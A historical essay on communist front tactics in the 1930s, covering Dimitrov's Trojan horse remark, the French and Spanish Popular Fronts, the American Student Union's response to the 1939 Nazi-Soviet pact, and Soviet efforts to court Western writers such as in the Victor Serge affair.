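In a passage of the report that became notorious, Dimitrov reminded the delegates that the Greeks, unable to break the walls of Troy, had got inside with the wooden horse. He said Communists should be willing to try "the same tactics" against the fascists, and he called anyone who found this humiliating "a windbag and not a revolutionary".

Dimitrov's wording shows that he meant fascist organizations, as does its place in his report, in a section on countries where fascists already ruled, mainly Germany and Italy. The fascists had banned independent unions and clubs and forced workers into their own, and Dimitrov wanted communists to follow the workers in. In Germany they were to put up popular candidates for shop steward, demand that officials of the Nazi Labor Front stand for election, and take up grievances over pay. He recommended similar work in the sports clubs,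 the Hitler Youth and the Italian leisure organization. The congress resolution, hosted by Michigan State University under the title *Dimitroff on the United Front* (1935), also instructs communists to enter "all fascist mass organizations" that had a legal monopoly.

Newspapers soon left the fascists out of the story. The New Zealand Herald's *Reds in Russia* (1935) reported a new official slogan: "We Communists must not disdain the tactics of the wooden horse of Troy." The paper attributed it to Dimitrov's closing speech, so he may have repeated the image there in shorter form. But a reader in Auckland would have concluded that Communists meant to use the tactic in that city.

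Three years later, Earl Browder also complained about American papers using the passage to argue that the Communist Party, which had just adopted the slogan "Communism Is Twentieth Century Americanism", planned to get inside democracy and destroy it. In *Three Years' Application of the Program of the Seventh World Congress*, Browder (1938) called this a forgery, quoted the passage at length and pointed out that it concerned countries under fascist rule.

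He was right about the target. If the papers printed Dimitrov's real words but cut the context, they misquoted him, and "forgery" is too strong a word. By Browder's count, the party had also printed and distributed half a million copies of the report in the United States, so anyone could check. He was unreliable in other respects, and in the same article he falsely claimed that Trotsky's American followers were working under fascist instructions.

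Other pages of Dimitrov's text support the critics better than the Trojan horse passage, which adds little because it concerns places where open work meant arrest. On India, he told communists to "carry on active work inside the organizations" belonging to the Indian National Congress, and to help a revolutionary wing form there. The Congress was a broad nationalist movement, not a fascist one. On the United States, he proposed a Workers' and Farmers' Party that would be "neither Socialist nor Communist", but he wanted communists to lead the movement to create it and never let the initiative pass to anti-communists. He also wanted small communist unions to join the large reformist ones while demanding the right to argue for their own views. Working inside other people's organizations was ordinary communist practice, and the rules on fractions had required it since 1924.

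But it does describe something very like a front. Dimitrov was content for people in these campaigns to consider themselves apolitical, or even to be followers of fascism. A German who signed a petition about overtime would not know that a communist had drafted it, and the organizer could not safely tell him. As in Lenin's Russia, the secrecy was meant mainly to evade the police, but it also hid from the supporter a risk he was running.

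### France: votes, strikes and the end of the alliance

French communists, Socialists and Radicals marched together in Paris on 14 July 1935, and in January 1936 they and their allies published a joint program. It promised to dissolve the armed leagues, relieve unemployment and reform the Bank of France. The communists sided with the Radicals to keep the program moderate, while many Socialists wanted more nationalization.

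France voted in two rounds, on 26 April and 3 May 1936. The parties of the alliance won about 5.5 million votes to the right's 4.2 million, and more than 370 of some 610 seats. McDermott and Agnew give figures for the communists' gains:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Communist share of the vote | 8.4% (1932) | 15.3% (1936) |
| Communist seats | 12 (1932) | 72 (1936) |
| Communist Party members | 87,000 (1935) | 326,500 (1937) |
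| Members of the main trade unions | 786,000 (1935) | 3,960,000 (1937) |

The French Communist Party's share of the vote nearly doubled between 1932 and 1936, but its seats rose sixfold, largely because of the second round of voting. In 1932 the communists had generally refused to withdraw in favor of better-placed Socialists, and had received little help in return. In 1936, under a public agreement, the allied parties mostly stood down for whichever of them had led in the first round, so Socialist and Radical voters helped elect communists.

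The communist and Socialist union federations merged in March 1936, and most of the new members joined during the strikes that followed the election. Communists gained control of important sections, particularly in manufacturing, but most of the four million members were not communists.

Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, became prime minister in June and invited the communists into his cabinet. The Comintern's secretariat had repeatedly warned them against joining, and they declined, saying they would support him from outside as a "ministry of the masses". The refusal was consistent with Dimitrov's report, which called for joining a government only when the state was paralyzed, and the French state was not. It also let the communists take credit for the reforms without being responsible for the budget.

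By the time Blum took office, strikers had occupied factories across the country. The employers agreed to raise wages and recognize the unions, and parliament passed a forty-hour week and two weeks' paid holiday. Middle-class voters, whom Thorez had courted at Nantes, saw red flags over the factories. Thorez told the strikers that one must know how to end a strike. If the communists had been using the Popular Front as cover for an early seizure of power, this was their best opportunity, but their leaders urged the strikers to return to work.

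McDermott and Agnew think two incompatible aims doomed the alliance. The communists wanted both a French government firm enough to stand with Moscow against Hitler and a mass following among workers. But the stronger they became at home, the more they frightened the Radicals and the less the Radicals wanted a Soviet alliance.

The French Popular Front also broke up for more ordinary reasons. Investors moved money abroad and the franc lost value. Blum refused to send arms to the Spanish Republic, and in December 1936 the communist deputies abstained in a vote of confidence on his foreign policy. He resigned in June 1937, when the Senate, where the Radicals were strong, denied him emergency financial powers. Radicals led the next governments, apart from a few weeks under Blum in the spring of 1938. That autumn the Radical prime minister, Édouard Daladier, signed the Munich agreement, which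 gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, and the communists voted against it. The Radicals formally left the alliance in November.

### Spain: from election pact to civil war

The Spanish Popular Front began as an election pact in January 1936 among liberal Republicans, Socialists, communists and several smaller groups. The smaller groups included the POUM (Workers' Party of Marxist Unification), an anti-Stalinist party based mainly in Catalonia. On 16 February the alliance won about 4.65 million votes, against about 4.5 million for the right. The electoral law gave most of a district's seats to the leading list, so this narrow lead produced a comfortable majority in parliament. The communists went from one seat to 17. The new government consisted entirely of Republicans.

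General Franco and other officers rose against Spain's Popular Front government in July 1936, and within a week Hitler and Mussolini were sending the rebels aid. Workers in much of the Republic's territory began a revolution in response, seizing factories and land. The Comintern did not encourage this. On 23 July Dimitrov told its secretariat that it would be "a fatal error" to emphasize soviets or the dictatorship of the proletariat then. In December Stalin advised the Socialist prime minister, Francisco Largo Caballero, to reassure the middle classes and keep the Republicans close to the government, so that Spain's enemies could not call it a communist republic.

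These instructions suggest that the moderate program was not meant only for the public, since communist leaders were giving the same advice in private. Stalin wanted Britain and France as allies, and a Spanish revolution would have alarmed both, so the instructions do not establish that he had become a democrat.

The Spanish party grew even faster than the French one. It claimed about 30,000 members early in 1936, a figure that may be too high, and about 250,000 in March 1937, not counting the allied party in Catalonia. The Soviet Union was the only major power willing to arm the Republic, and its weapons helped save Madrid in November 1936. The Comintern recruited up to 40,000 foreign volunteers for the International Brigades. The communists also defended small farmers and shopkeepers against forced collectivization, which attracted people who had no interest in Marx. Unlike the French party,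 the Spanish one took cabinet seats, in September 1936.

The arms came with some 2,000 Soviet advisers and an unknown number of secret police. In December 1936 and February 1937, the Comintern's presidium told the Spanish party that victory required the "complete and final crushing" of the Trotskyists, whom it called agents of fascism. By Trotskyists it meant the POUM, although Trotsky had broken with that party, partly because it had signed the election pact. The POUM's real offenses were wanting revolution during the war and denouncing Stalin's show trials in its newspaper.

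In May 1937 police under a communist chief tried to take over the Barcelona telephone exchange, which anarchists controlled. Several days of street fighting followed, killing hundreds. The POUM sided with the anarchists, and the communist ministers demanded that Largo Caballero ban it. He refused, his government fell, and Juan Negrín, a Socialist more willing to work with the communists, replaced him. In June the police arrested the POUM's leaders and the government outlawed the party. Soviet agents took its best-known leader, Andreu Nin, to a secret prison and killed him, while communists claimed he had escaped to the fascists. In 1938 a Spanish court convicted the other leaders over the May fighting but rejected the charge that they had spied for Franco.

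McDermott and Agnew describe the events of May as a murderous attack on the POUM and the anarchists, and consider the guilt of Comintern officials in the bloodshed beyond reasonable doubt. The street fighting was more confused, with armed groups on both sides. There is much stronger evidence of a planned campaign in the June arrests and Nin's murder, which followed months of instructions from Moscow.

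They also argue that the repression split the Republic's defenders and helped Franco to win. This is likely, though German and Italian support and Franco's better army would have been hard to overcome anyway. They side with the communists on the main military question. A single army under one command made sense against Franco's troops, and liberals and moderate Socialists supported it for that reason, but building it did not require the communists to kill Nin.

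### Why an open alliance was not a front

The communists signed the Popular Front program as a party, so Blum knew they were involved. Shortly before the pact of July 1934, he wrote that he remained convinced the change in the French party resulted from "instructions emanating from Moscow", but he went ahead with the pact. Parties in an open coalition like this could bargain over the program, count the communists' votes and leave, as the Radicals eventually did. Members of a front organization found all of this harder, because the communists organized inside it as a fraction acted like ordinary members.

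The two kinds of organization could still operate together. The ten bodies that formed the French alliance in 1935 included the Amsterdam-Pleyel movement, the successor to the peace congress of 1932. The communists were therefore represented separately by their party, their trade union federation and a front. Experienced politicians knew this, but an ordinary supporter reading the list would have seen ten independent organizations.

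The Comintern could also direct an open party in secret. The congress instructed the Executive to stop intervening, as a rule, in the parties' internal affairs. The Executive withdrew its representatives from other countries but kept them in Belgium and in France and Spain, where the Popular Front mattered most. French Socialists negotiated with Thorez and not with Fried, the Executive's representative, who worked under the name Clément. In Spain the Socialist and communist youth organizations merged in April 1936, and by the end of the year the leaders from the Socialist side were joining the Communist Party. Many young Socialists were then members of a communist organization they had not applied to join.

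The POUM's fate shows another limit of openness. The party had signed the same pact as the communists and knew who they were, but this did not protect its leaders once the communists had influence over the police.

Trotsky objected to the alliance because it included liberals. He argued that the Radicals represented French capitalism and would block any serious attack on it, so workers who allied with them gave up their own program in advance. He thought the middle classes were leaving such parties because they wanted bold action, and would follow the workers if the workers offered it. Writers in his tradition have repeated the charge. Hallas calls the policy class collaboration in the interests of Stalin's foreign policy, and WSWS, a Trotskyist site, describes it as the political subordination of the working class to the bourgeoisie.

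The French Radicals did much of what Trotsky expected. They lost seats in 1936, resisted further reforms and eventually left the alliance. His alternative is harder to assess. Dimitrov had told the congress that only about one million of France's eleven million workers belonged to any party or union, and that peasants and the urban middle class made up most of the population even in industrial countries. A government of workers alone would have faced the army and the Senate with less support than Blum had. Defenders of the Popular Front can also argue that French workers won the forty-hour week and paid holidays under the alliance, not under the "class against class" line, though the strikers deserve at least as much credit for these gains as the parties do.

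Liberals and moderate socialists worried about the communists' aims, because the communists defended parliament while intending to replace it with soviets when they could. Thorez told the congress itself that unity with the Socialists had to rest on preparation for armed insurrection. Conditions in the Soviet Union made these worries more urgent. A few years after a German court acquitted Popov and Tanev in 1933, the Soviet Union sent them to labor camps. Stalin's police also shot Piatnitsky and Béla Kun, the Comintern officials who had overseen Münzenberg's campaigns.

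The communists replied that they had hidden nothing. This is largely true of their aims, as the half million American copies of Dimitrov's report show. They also said that the immediate choice was between democracy and fascism, so allies could settle the rest later. The historian Eric Hobsbawm went further and saw the Popular Front as a turning point, when communists began to look for a democratic road to socialism without saying so. Togliatti's idea, in October 1936, that Spain might become a "new type of democratic republic" supports Hobsbawm's view, but the terms Dimitrov set for merging with the socialists do not.

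Partners could read the communists' long-term aims in print, but they could not know how long the short-term ones would last. Blum could negotiate with Thorez over wages and seats, but not over the Soviet foreign policy on which the communists' commitment to the alliance depended. That policy changed in August 1939. New Politics, a left-wing journal critical of the Popular Front, notes that communists returned to the alliance in 1941 and continued it into the postwar years.

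## The American Student Union and the test of the 1939 pact

Within weeks of the German-Soviet pact of 23 August 1939, American communists were describing the war against Hitler as a quarrel between rival empires that the United States should stay out of. Anyone who took their policy from the party had to adopt the new position, but Hitler was no less dangerous than before, so people who had joined an organization to oppose fascism had no obvious reason to change their policy.

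This makes the pact something like a natural experiment. Before August 1939, a communist and an anti-fascist liberal on the same committee would usually vote the same way, so an outsider could not tell which of them was leading the other. After the pact, one would expect them to disagree. The American Student Union is a useful case because its members voted repeatedly on foreign policy, and student newspapers reported many of the results.

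### A merger of communists and socialists

The American Student Union was formed by a merger at Columbus, Ohio, in Christmas week of 1935. Communist students, mostly from City College and Columbia University in New York, had founded one of the merging groups, the National Student League, in 1931 without being asked to by the party. According to Hal Draper's *The Student Movement of the Thirties* (1965), the leaders of the Young Communist League, the party's youth organization, thought students were unreliable members of the middle class and took up the new group only after it had begun to win recruits. Draper was a socialist student leader at the time and a bitter opponent of the communists, so he had no reason to make their student work look spontaneous.

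His brother Theodore, who edited the group's magazine as a fellow traveler and later became a historian of American communism, gives a similar account in The New York Review of Books. He adds that the group's communist members still decided its activities in advance at fraction meetings. One former member recalled joining the Young Communist League after discovering that the decisions were made there.

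The other group was the socialist-led Student League for Industrial Democracy. The communists proposed the merger, and their magazine, Student Review (1935), reported that they had urged it in a letter to the socialists' executive meeting of 29 June. The two sides agreed to name equal numbers to the national committee and leave the remaining seats for liberals who belonged to neither group. Three socialists took national offices, including Joseph Lash as executive secretary. Communists and their allies became field secretary, high school chairman and magazine editor. On the morning of the vote, the communists tried to strike Hal Draper's name from the socialist list, but gave way when the socialists threatened to call off the agreement.

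The two groups had about 5,000 members between them. Robert Cohen, the leading historian of the movement, puts the Student Union's peak membership at some 20,000 in *American Student Union*, though the journalist Murray Kempton counted 12,000 members and another 8,000 who had not paid their dues. Cohen says the Union's annual peace demonstrations drew more than 500,000 students in both 1936 and 1937. By then many colleges were canceling classes for an hour and lending their auditoriums, so the totals included students who had gone along with the rest of the campus.

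### What the members knew

Anyone active in the Student Union knew it had communists in it. As Hal Draper wrote in *For a Left Wing in the American Student Union* (1937), it had been "no secret" that young socialists and young communists led the movement. The Young Communist League even published a bulletin at the University of Wisconsin assuring students that its members also worried about baseball, ping-pong and dating.

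Individual leaders were less open. Theodore Draper writes that communists completely controlled the Student Union by the later 1930s and were behind the scenes only in that they did not reveal their party membership. He says the party recruited Lash, but his brother Hal, who sat on the national committee with Lash, calls Lash a fellow traveler. An ordinary member at a small college could hardly have known more about Lash's ties to the party than Hal did.

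The American Youth Congress, a federation of youth organizations founded in 1934, had a similar mixture of openness and secrecy. It had no individual members but claimed to represent 4.5 million young people through its affiliates, and it shared many activists with the Student Union. VCU Libraries' *Youth Finds Its Own Answers*, a 1939 article, noted that the Young Communist League appeared on the list of delegations "in black and white". A church youth group could therefore see that it was sitting beside communists, but not that Gil Green, the League's head, had secretly recruited the Congress's top officers and packed its main committees. In the passage that Theodore Draper quotes from Cohen's book, Cohen objects to the secrecy and not to the number of communists, who had as much right as anyone else to compete for office.

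Green described how closely Moscow watched this work. He could evidently argue with his superiors, but they made the final decision. In November 1934 the communist youth international accused him of taking part in a "mixed-class movement", meaning the Youth Congress. He argued for three weeks under threat of removal, until the Comintern's secretariat dropped the charge. Georgi Dimitrov had been pressing for broader alliances. Theodore Draper thinks the American communists would have broken with the Congress if the secretariat had upheld the charge.

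### The reversal of 1937

The Student Union had reversed its foreign policy once before the pact. At its founding it voted 244 to 49 to endorse the Oxford Pledge, a promise not to support the United States government in any war. The pledge took its name from a 1933 debate at Oxford University. Two years after the founding, the convention at Vassar College voted 282 to 108 to drop the pledge in favor of collective security, meaning joint action by governments against aggressors. Lash led the campaign for the change.

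President Roosevelt, whose own policy was moving the same way, sent the Vassar delegates a greeting. The college's chronology dates it to 27 December 1937 and quotes him as having no "great anxiety about the future success of our democratic system". Hal Draper remembers a presidential greeting at the following year's convention, so Roosevelt may have written twice. The Vassar delegates also voted to boycott Japanese goods and threw their silk stockings and neckties on a bonfire.

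Hal Draper blamed the change on the Young Communist League, which had wanted it. But students had other good reasons to abandon the pledge in 1937. Japan had invaded China that summer, Hitler was arming Franco, and several Student Union members had died fighting for the Spanish Republic. The communists also lost some support over the new policy. Harvard's members endorsed it by only 109 to 90, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Will Not Go to Fight Abroad, New HSU Plank*. The party line and the news from abroad both pushed students to drop the pledge, so the vote at Vassar is poor evidence of which one persuaded them.

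The alliance with the New Deal drew crowds. The Barnard Bulletin (1939) reported 750 delegates and observers from 183 colleges and high schools at the December 1938 convention in New York. At a rally with a swing band and cheerleaders, students cheered for democracy to beat reaction.

### Why Finland was a better test than the war

The pact was an imperfect test of students' motives, because Germany invaded Poland nine days later and Britain and France declared war. A student who had supported collective security as a way to prevent war could sincerely have changed his mind once war had begun. The Soviet invasion of Finland on 30 November 1939 raised a narrower question. The table shows how students with different motives might have been expected to respond.

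| Main motive | An alliance against Hitler, 1938 | Aid to Britain and France, winter 1939–40 | Condemning the invasion of Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the party line | For | Against | Against |
| Opposition to fascism | For | For | For |
| Opposition to any American part in a war | Against | Against | For, without sending arms |
| Opposition to fascism, but fear of American involvement once war began | For | Against | For, without sending arms |

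Students in the first and last rows would have changed their views on Britain and France at the same time and disagreed only about Finland.

Harvard's chapter debated the invasion on 12 December, in what The Harvard Crimson's *Condemnation of Soviet Union Result of Stormy HSU Meeting* (1939) called its largest meeting yet. The members condemned "Russian aggression against Finland", and only 23 of the 87 who voted wanted to defend the Soviet action as self-defense. But they also wanted strict neutrality, and opposed both an American loan to Finland and the "moral embargo", Roosevelt's request that companies stop selling certain goods to the Soviet Union.

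The members also elected officers that evening. A candidate who supported the Soviet Union got 34 of the 126 votes for president, or 27 percent, almost the same share as the motion defending the invasion. Yet by the *Crimson*'s count, communist sympathizers won four of the seven seats on the executive board. All three candidates for president had opposed a purge of Young Communist League members, to nearly unanimous applause, so members may simply have voted for hard workers they liked. The sympathizers may also have gained from voting as a bloc.

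### The vote at Madison

About 400 delegates met in Madison, Wisconsin, during Christmas week. The fullest report is in the Barnard Bulletin's *Flickinger Wins Honor Board Post* (1940), an issue that led with a college election. Bert Witt, who chaired the resolutions committee, presented a long peace resolution that the committee had approved with one abstention, on a single paragraph. The resolution called the war between Germany and the Allies imperialist and blamed it on German aggression and on Britain's hope of "launching a war against the Soviet Union". It opposed a $10 million loan to Finland, the sale of 44 navy planes to the Finns and the moral embargo.

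A Harvard delegate moved an amendment that condemned the invasion as "a clear act of aggression" and added that the Student Union did not want to see American neutrality prejudiced. Lash and the national secretary, Molly Yard, who were both leaving office, supported it, but the convention rejected it by 322 votes to 49. On the last day the delegates elected Witt to succeed Lash.

Not all of the 322 were communists. Some wanted to leave the question to local chapters, and some did not want to endanger agreement on the main resolution. Others said the situation in Finland was still unclear.

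Many delegates also opposed war for their own reasons, as American students had for years. In a 1933 poll of 920 Columbia students, 31 percent called themselves absolute pacifists and another 52 percent said they would fight only if the country were invaded. *Barnard, Columbia Polls Reveal Student Opinion On Anti-War Measures*, a Barnard Bulletin report from October 1939, showed that most students still refused to enter the European war unless the United States was attacked. But they cared who won, and they favored lifting the arms embargo so that countries at war, in practice Britain and France, could buy American weapons for cash.

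Alan Gottlieb, the new president of the Harvard chapter, led the campaign to condemn the invasion, but he told the *Crimson* that the main reason for the vote at Madison was "the fear of compromising our neutrality". His explanation deserves some weight because he opposed the majority.

Neutrality explains the opposition to loans and planes much better than it explains the vote on the amendment, which asked for no aid and itself promised neutrality. The same peace resolution also took China's side in its war with Japan, recognizing the war as a struggle against Japanese aggression and urging "full support to China". *Moscow, Wisconsin*, a Harvard Crimson editorial on the convention, noted that the organization had also strongly condemned Germany and Italy. The simplest explanation for the exception made for the Soviet Union is the party line.

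The vote alone cannot distinguish delegates under party discipline from fellow travelers who had never attended a fraction meeting but sincerely believed the Soviet Union was defending itself. Evidence that the party directed delegates has to come from other sources, such as Cohen's interviews and Theodore Draper's memories of the earlier student league. The timing also helps, because the change of 1939 took four months, while the change of 1937 had taken two years against a well-organized socialist minority. Most of that minority had left by 1939.

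### Delegates and members

Gottlieb believed that a few people had "steam-rollered" a liberal majority. The Harvard Crimson's *Gottlieb Initiates ASU Referendum* reported that he formed a Liberal Caucus at Madison and appealed to all members for a referendum. He needed the support of a tenth of the 7,000 members or a tenth of the 100 chapters. The convention had voted down a proposal for a referendum, according to Hal Draper, but the National Executive Committee now called one. The Harvard Crimson's *A.S.U. Will Vote on Bill Condemning Soviets* said that members would vote by secret ballot on both the amendment and the peace resolution, and that the national office in New York would count the votes.

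The members may well have disagreed with their delegates. Delegates had to give up part of the Christmas holiday to go to Wisconsin, so the convention would have attracted the most committed people. If a chapter elected all its delegates by simple majority, a group with 55 percent of the votes could win every seat. Hal Draper had asked for proportional representation in 1937 to prevent this.

The organizers also had the advantage of preparing the agenda. Witt's committee brought a finished resolution with almost unanimous support, while the critics had to move an amendment and risked appearing to split the movement. A secret ballot at home would remove most of these advantages.

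Gottlieb's own chapter approved the national platform but reaffirmed its condemnation of the invasion. The Harvard Crimson's *Kirkland Compromise* called this "not exactly consistent" but wise. Gottlieb argued that the Student Union had taken five years to build, and that breaking it up would leave students without an organization to keep America out of war when they most needed one. The leaders who had defeated him at Madison could have made the same appeal to unity.

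The referendum failed. The Harvard Crimson's *Whither the H. S. U.?* reported the defeat without a count or turnout, so it is unclear how much of the membership endorsed the convention's decision. But the result counts against the *Crimson*'s earlier claim that an "overwhelming majority" of members were liberals who would reject that decision. The *Crimson* may have been generalizing from Harvard, while the movement's largest demonstrations had been at the New York city colleges, where communists were stronger.

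Some of the liberals had also resigned before they could vote. Muriel Gravell, president of the chapter at Radcliffe, Harvard's sister college, left because she feared "becoming a tool of the Communist Party". In The Harvard Crimson's *"No Tool of Russia," Head of Radcliffe A.S.U. Quits*, she gave Gottlieb's campaign only a slight chance. Each such resignation made his defeat more likely. If, for example, 4,000 of the 7,000 members wanted to condemn the invasion but 1,500 of them resigned in disgust before the ballot, the motion would lose by 3,000 to 2,500, and the national leaders could accurately say that the members had supported them.

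### Lash, Eleanor Roosevelt and the end

Harvard's chapter stayed in the Student Union after the referendum, although it had hinted that it would leave. Half of its dues went to the national office, and its membership was already shrinking. Gottlieb put national membership at 7,000, well below even Kempton's peak figure of 12,000, though the convention still claimed to represent 20,000 students. In a straw poll at City College during the 1940 presidential campaign, communists received 126 of 2,656 votes, or 5 percent, compared with 28 percent at Brooklyn College two years earlier. Hal Draper is probably right that the pact accounts for much of the gap, although the polls were taken at different colleges.

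Lash had followed the first reversal but refused to follow the second. In 1937 he wrote that the Student Union would support no war the American government might undertake, but by that December he was leading the campaign to drop the pledge. Time magazine quoted that statement against him after he had broken with his former allies and come to support the war. Hal Draper, who despised his politics, thought Lash "really believed what he had been saying about collective security". In The Harvard Crimson's *Lash Blasts Principles Behind Stand of Student Union*, Lash said that he had split with the organization when it called Churchill's government imperialist and denied that Britain needed aid. Churchill took office in May 1940, so by this account Lash made his final break several months after losing his post.

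The Youth Congress lost its most valuable friend, Eleanor Roosevelt. She had invited its leaders to tea at the White House, and when a congressional committee investigated the student movement in 1939, she defended the young people it accused. In February 1940 the Congress brought several thousand young people to Washington to demand jobs and strict neutrality. President Roosevelt told them from the White House portico that it was "unadulterated twaddle" to say a loan to Finland would force America into an imperialist war, and some of them booed. The National Park Service writes that communists in the leadership had maneuvered the Congress into supporting the pact, which alienated Mrs. Roosevelt and many others. Altbach writes in *The Thirties* that the Congress was finished by mid-1940, and blames conservative red-baiting as well as Soviet policy changes.

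Nobody opposed the leadership at the Student Union's convention in December 1940. Barnard Bulletin's *Opposing Views Debate U.S. Policy* (1941) reported that the union's supporters at Barnard were still defending its policy the following February, in a debate against students who wanted to aid Britain. The organization collapsed later that year. By then, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June had led American communists to support the war against Hitler again. Lash had lost his place for supporting that same policy. Theodore Draper thinks the communists could have kept both the Student Union and the Youth Congress if they had waited for this change before driving out their critics.

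## Writers and intellectuals as fellow travelers

Communists needed votes at student conventions, but from famous writers they wanted the use of their names and, if possible, a book. Trotsky had used "fellow traveler" for certain Russian authors, and the term suited many of the Western writers who supported the Soviet Union in the 1930s, since most never joined the party. Historians know more about these writers than about the students because the writers left diaries and letters, and their Soviet hosts filed reports on them. In several cases, historians can compare what a writer knew with what he published.

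### The Paris congress of June 1935

The International Congress of Writers for the Defense of Culture met in Paris from 21 to 25 June 1935, at the Mutualité, a large hall on the Left Bank. Nearly 300 writers came from 38 countries, according to Scheller (2015). André Gide, one of the most admired novelists in France, opened the congress by declaring his belief in communism. André Malraux, E. M. Forster, Aldous Huxley, Bertolt Brecht and Heinrich Mann also spoke. There was a heatwave that week, but the hall was full on all five nights.

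The German National Library's *First International Congress of Writers for the Defence of Culture, Paris 1935* records that, according to the invitation to the congress, "several writers" had taken the initiative. This was partly true, since some French writers had come home from the Soviet writers' congress of August 1934 eager to hold something similar in Paris. But that September, Ilya Ehrenburg, a Soviet novelist and newspaper correspondent based in Paris, had written to Stalin to propose a broad anti-fascist organization of writers. He thought the existing organization, the International Association of Revolutionary Writers (MORP), was driving well-known authors away. Stalin agreed and told his deputies to take the matter up.

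The critic Jean Guéhenno, who attended the congress, later wrote that the Communist Party had organized it "on orders from Moscow". Greeman accepts his account in *The Victor Serge Affair and the French Literary Left*. Gruber credits Münzenberg instead, but Ehrenburg has the better claim. A 1983 review in Partisan Review reports that Herbert Lottman's history of the Left Bank also puts Ehrenburg at the center of Soviet efforts to win over French writers.

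It is less clear who paid. Guéhenno was writing about orders, not money. Moscow presumably paid for its own delegation and very probably for some of the other costs, but the amounts are uncertain.

The French organizers had some bargaining power over the Soviet delegation but less say over the purpose of the congress. When Maxim Gorky, the delegation's star, failed to appear, Gide and Malraux insisted that Moscow send Isaac Babel and Boris Pasternak, and it did. Shattuck (1984) argues that the congress was meant to build a popular front of intellectuals, and that without one the socialist and radical press would have given the political Popular Front a cooler welcome. Both fronts were meant to unite liberals and communists against Hitler, but the writers had no program to negotiate, as the parties did, and the organizers had decided not to allow discussion of Soviet censorship.

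### The case of Victor Serge

Victor Serge, born in Brussels to Russian exiles, wrote his books in French. He joined the Bolsheviks in 1919 and later sided with Trotsky's opposition. Soviet police arrested him in March 1933, and by 1935 he was in exile at Orenburg, on the Ural river. His friends in Paris, led by the socialist Magdeleine Paz, had been campaigning for him for two years. At one annual convention, a French teachers' federation voted 242 to 170 to demand his release and collected more than twice as much money for him as for Ernst Thälmann, Hitler's best-known communist prisoner. Few writers in left-wing Paris can have been unaware of the case by 1935.

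The organizers of the congress certainly knew about it, because Paz and two other supporters of Serge were on the list of speakers. The official program also included a session on censorship and writers in exile. But no one named Serge from the platform until the fourth evening, when Gaetano Salvemini, a historian who had fled Mussolini's Italy, did so. He said he would have no right to protest against the German and Italian secret police if he made himself forget the Soviet one.

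There was an uproar in the hall. The playwright Henri-René Lenormand remembered Malraux threatening to expel anyone who mentioned Serge. The organizers changed the order of speakers, and when Serge's friends protested, stewards surrounded them. One of the friends, the novelist Henry Poulaille, walked out and took his own photograph down from the lobby display.

The next afternoon Malraux let Paz and the Belgian novelist Charles Plisnier speak to a small audience in an upstairs room. People whistled to drown out Paz while Malraux tried to quiet them. Soviet delegates replied that they had never heard of a writer named Victor Serge, only of a counter-revolutionary named Kibalchich, which was Serge's real name. They accused him of involvement in the December 1934 murder of Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party leader, although Serge had already spent nearly 21 months in prison and exile when Kirov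 was killed. Pasternak, who knew Serge, said nothing. Gide closed the session by saying that confidence in the Soviet Union was "the greatest proof of love that we can give it".

It was the only session at which nobody kept a stenographic record. According to Greeman, the communist press printed the accusations and Gide's closing words but not the speeches by Paz and Plisnier. Poulaille thought his noisy exit had done more good, since reporters had seen it.

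Gide was uneasy enough to take a letter to the Soviet ambassador. He refused to plead for Serge, but reminded the ambassador of the Dreyfus affair, in which the French army had greatly harmed itself by defending a wrongful conviction. On 28 June, three days after the congress ended, the novelist Romain Rolland raised the case with Stalin in Moscow. Stalin first said that he did not know Serge, then recalled that "Trotskyists" had just started a debate about him in Paris, and said that Serge could leave at any time. Genrikh Yagoda, the head of the secret police, told Rolland that the French would tire of Serge within three months.

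Serge left the Soviet Union in April 1936, after Belgium gave him a visa. Rolland had complained that public protests got in the way of quiet diplomacy, but Stalin's reference to Paris suggests that it worked because of the protests. Greeman thinks Stalin had decided to free Serge even before Rolland arrived. He relies partly on a Polish intelligence report that Soviet delegates in Paris were hinting at this. The report seems to have listed the poet Osip Mandelstam, who was alive, among those executed for Kirov's murder, so it is weak evidence by itself.

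### Visits, translations and meals

The main host of foreign intellectuals in Moscow was VOKS, the All-Union Society for Cultural Relations with Foreign Countries. The Communist Party and the Soviet state founded it in 1925, and its first head was Olga Kameneva, Trotsky's sister. VOKS presented itself to visitors as an independent cultural society, but a London Review of Books review of *Showcasing the Great Experiment* calls it "quasi-official". In *Western Intellectuals and the Soviet Union, 1920–40*, Stern draws on the society's archives to show that one of its aims was to turn sympathetic foreigners into "conduits of influence".

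MORP had tried bullying writers. In 1932 it and its French branch forced the young poet Louis Aragon to renounce his surrealist friends in writing. Aragon gave in because he badly wanted a place in the communist literary world. Bullying did not work on Rolland, who was already famous and took offense easily.

Mikhail Apletin, who had worked for VOKS before he became MORP's secretary, preferred charm. Stern describes his plan for a visit by the French novelist Victor Margueritte, who was thinking of writing a series of novels about the Soviet Union. Newspapers would announce his arrival and carry articles about him by authors Apletin had already chosen. The Writers' Club would display his translated books and hold an evening in his honor. Writers who spoke French would keep him company, along with a "politically prepared interpreter". In his first few days, Margueritte would see certain films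 and plays to inspire his work. Apletin described all this with the verb *obstavit'*, which can mean "to stage". A publisher might do half of these things for an author on tour, but the publisher's purpose would be obvious to the author.

Margueritte never came, so his reaction is unknown. Visitors saw the new Moscow Metro, model nurseries and the Bolshevo commune for young offenders. Their interpreters reported what they said and whether they seemed friendly, using standard forms from 1936 onward. Stern warns that interpreters often exaggerated to please their superiors.

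They also recorded some embarrassing failures. One brought a party of tourists to a collective farm near Moscow and found dirty children, swarms of flies and "destitution and nothing else". In 1936 Gabrielle Duchêne, who ran the French society for cultural relations with the Soviet Union, accidentally saw the worst dormitory at Bolshevo. An inmate there introduced himself as the stepson of the sculptor Jacques Lipchitz and asked her to take a message to his mother in France. The stepson had disappeared during a visit years earlier. VOKS referred the matter to its secret department.

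But these tours converted few skeptics because few took them. Most visitors came through friends who had been before, and they asked to see places that were already on the VOKS list.

Soviet publishers also flattered favored foreign authors by printing their books in runs of hundreds of thousands. The Soviet Union had not joined the international copyright convention, so it did not have to pay them, and any royalties were a favor it could withdraw. In the summer of 1932, with famine approaching in Ukraine, a MORP official asked the Comintern to let foreign writers use a special food store. He feared that shortages might otherwise "negatively reflect upon the quality of their creative work".

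Stern concludes that the idealistic, disinterested supporter is a myth, but she has shown only that money mattered to some supporters. The Bavarian novelist Oskar Maria Graf stopped sending MORP articles because it owed him for earlier ones, and the critic Walter Benjamin repeatedly reminded a Moscow journal about unpaid fees. Both men were refugees who had lost their German market, and a writer who wants payment for an article may still believe what it says.

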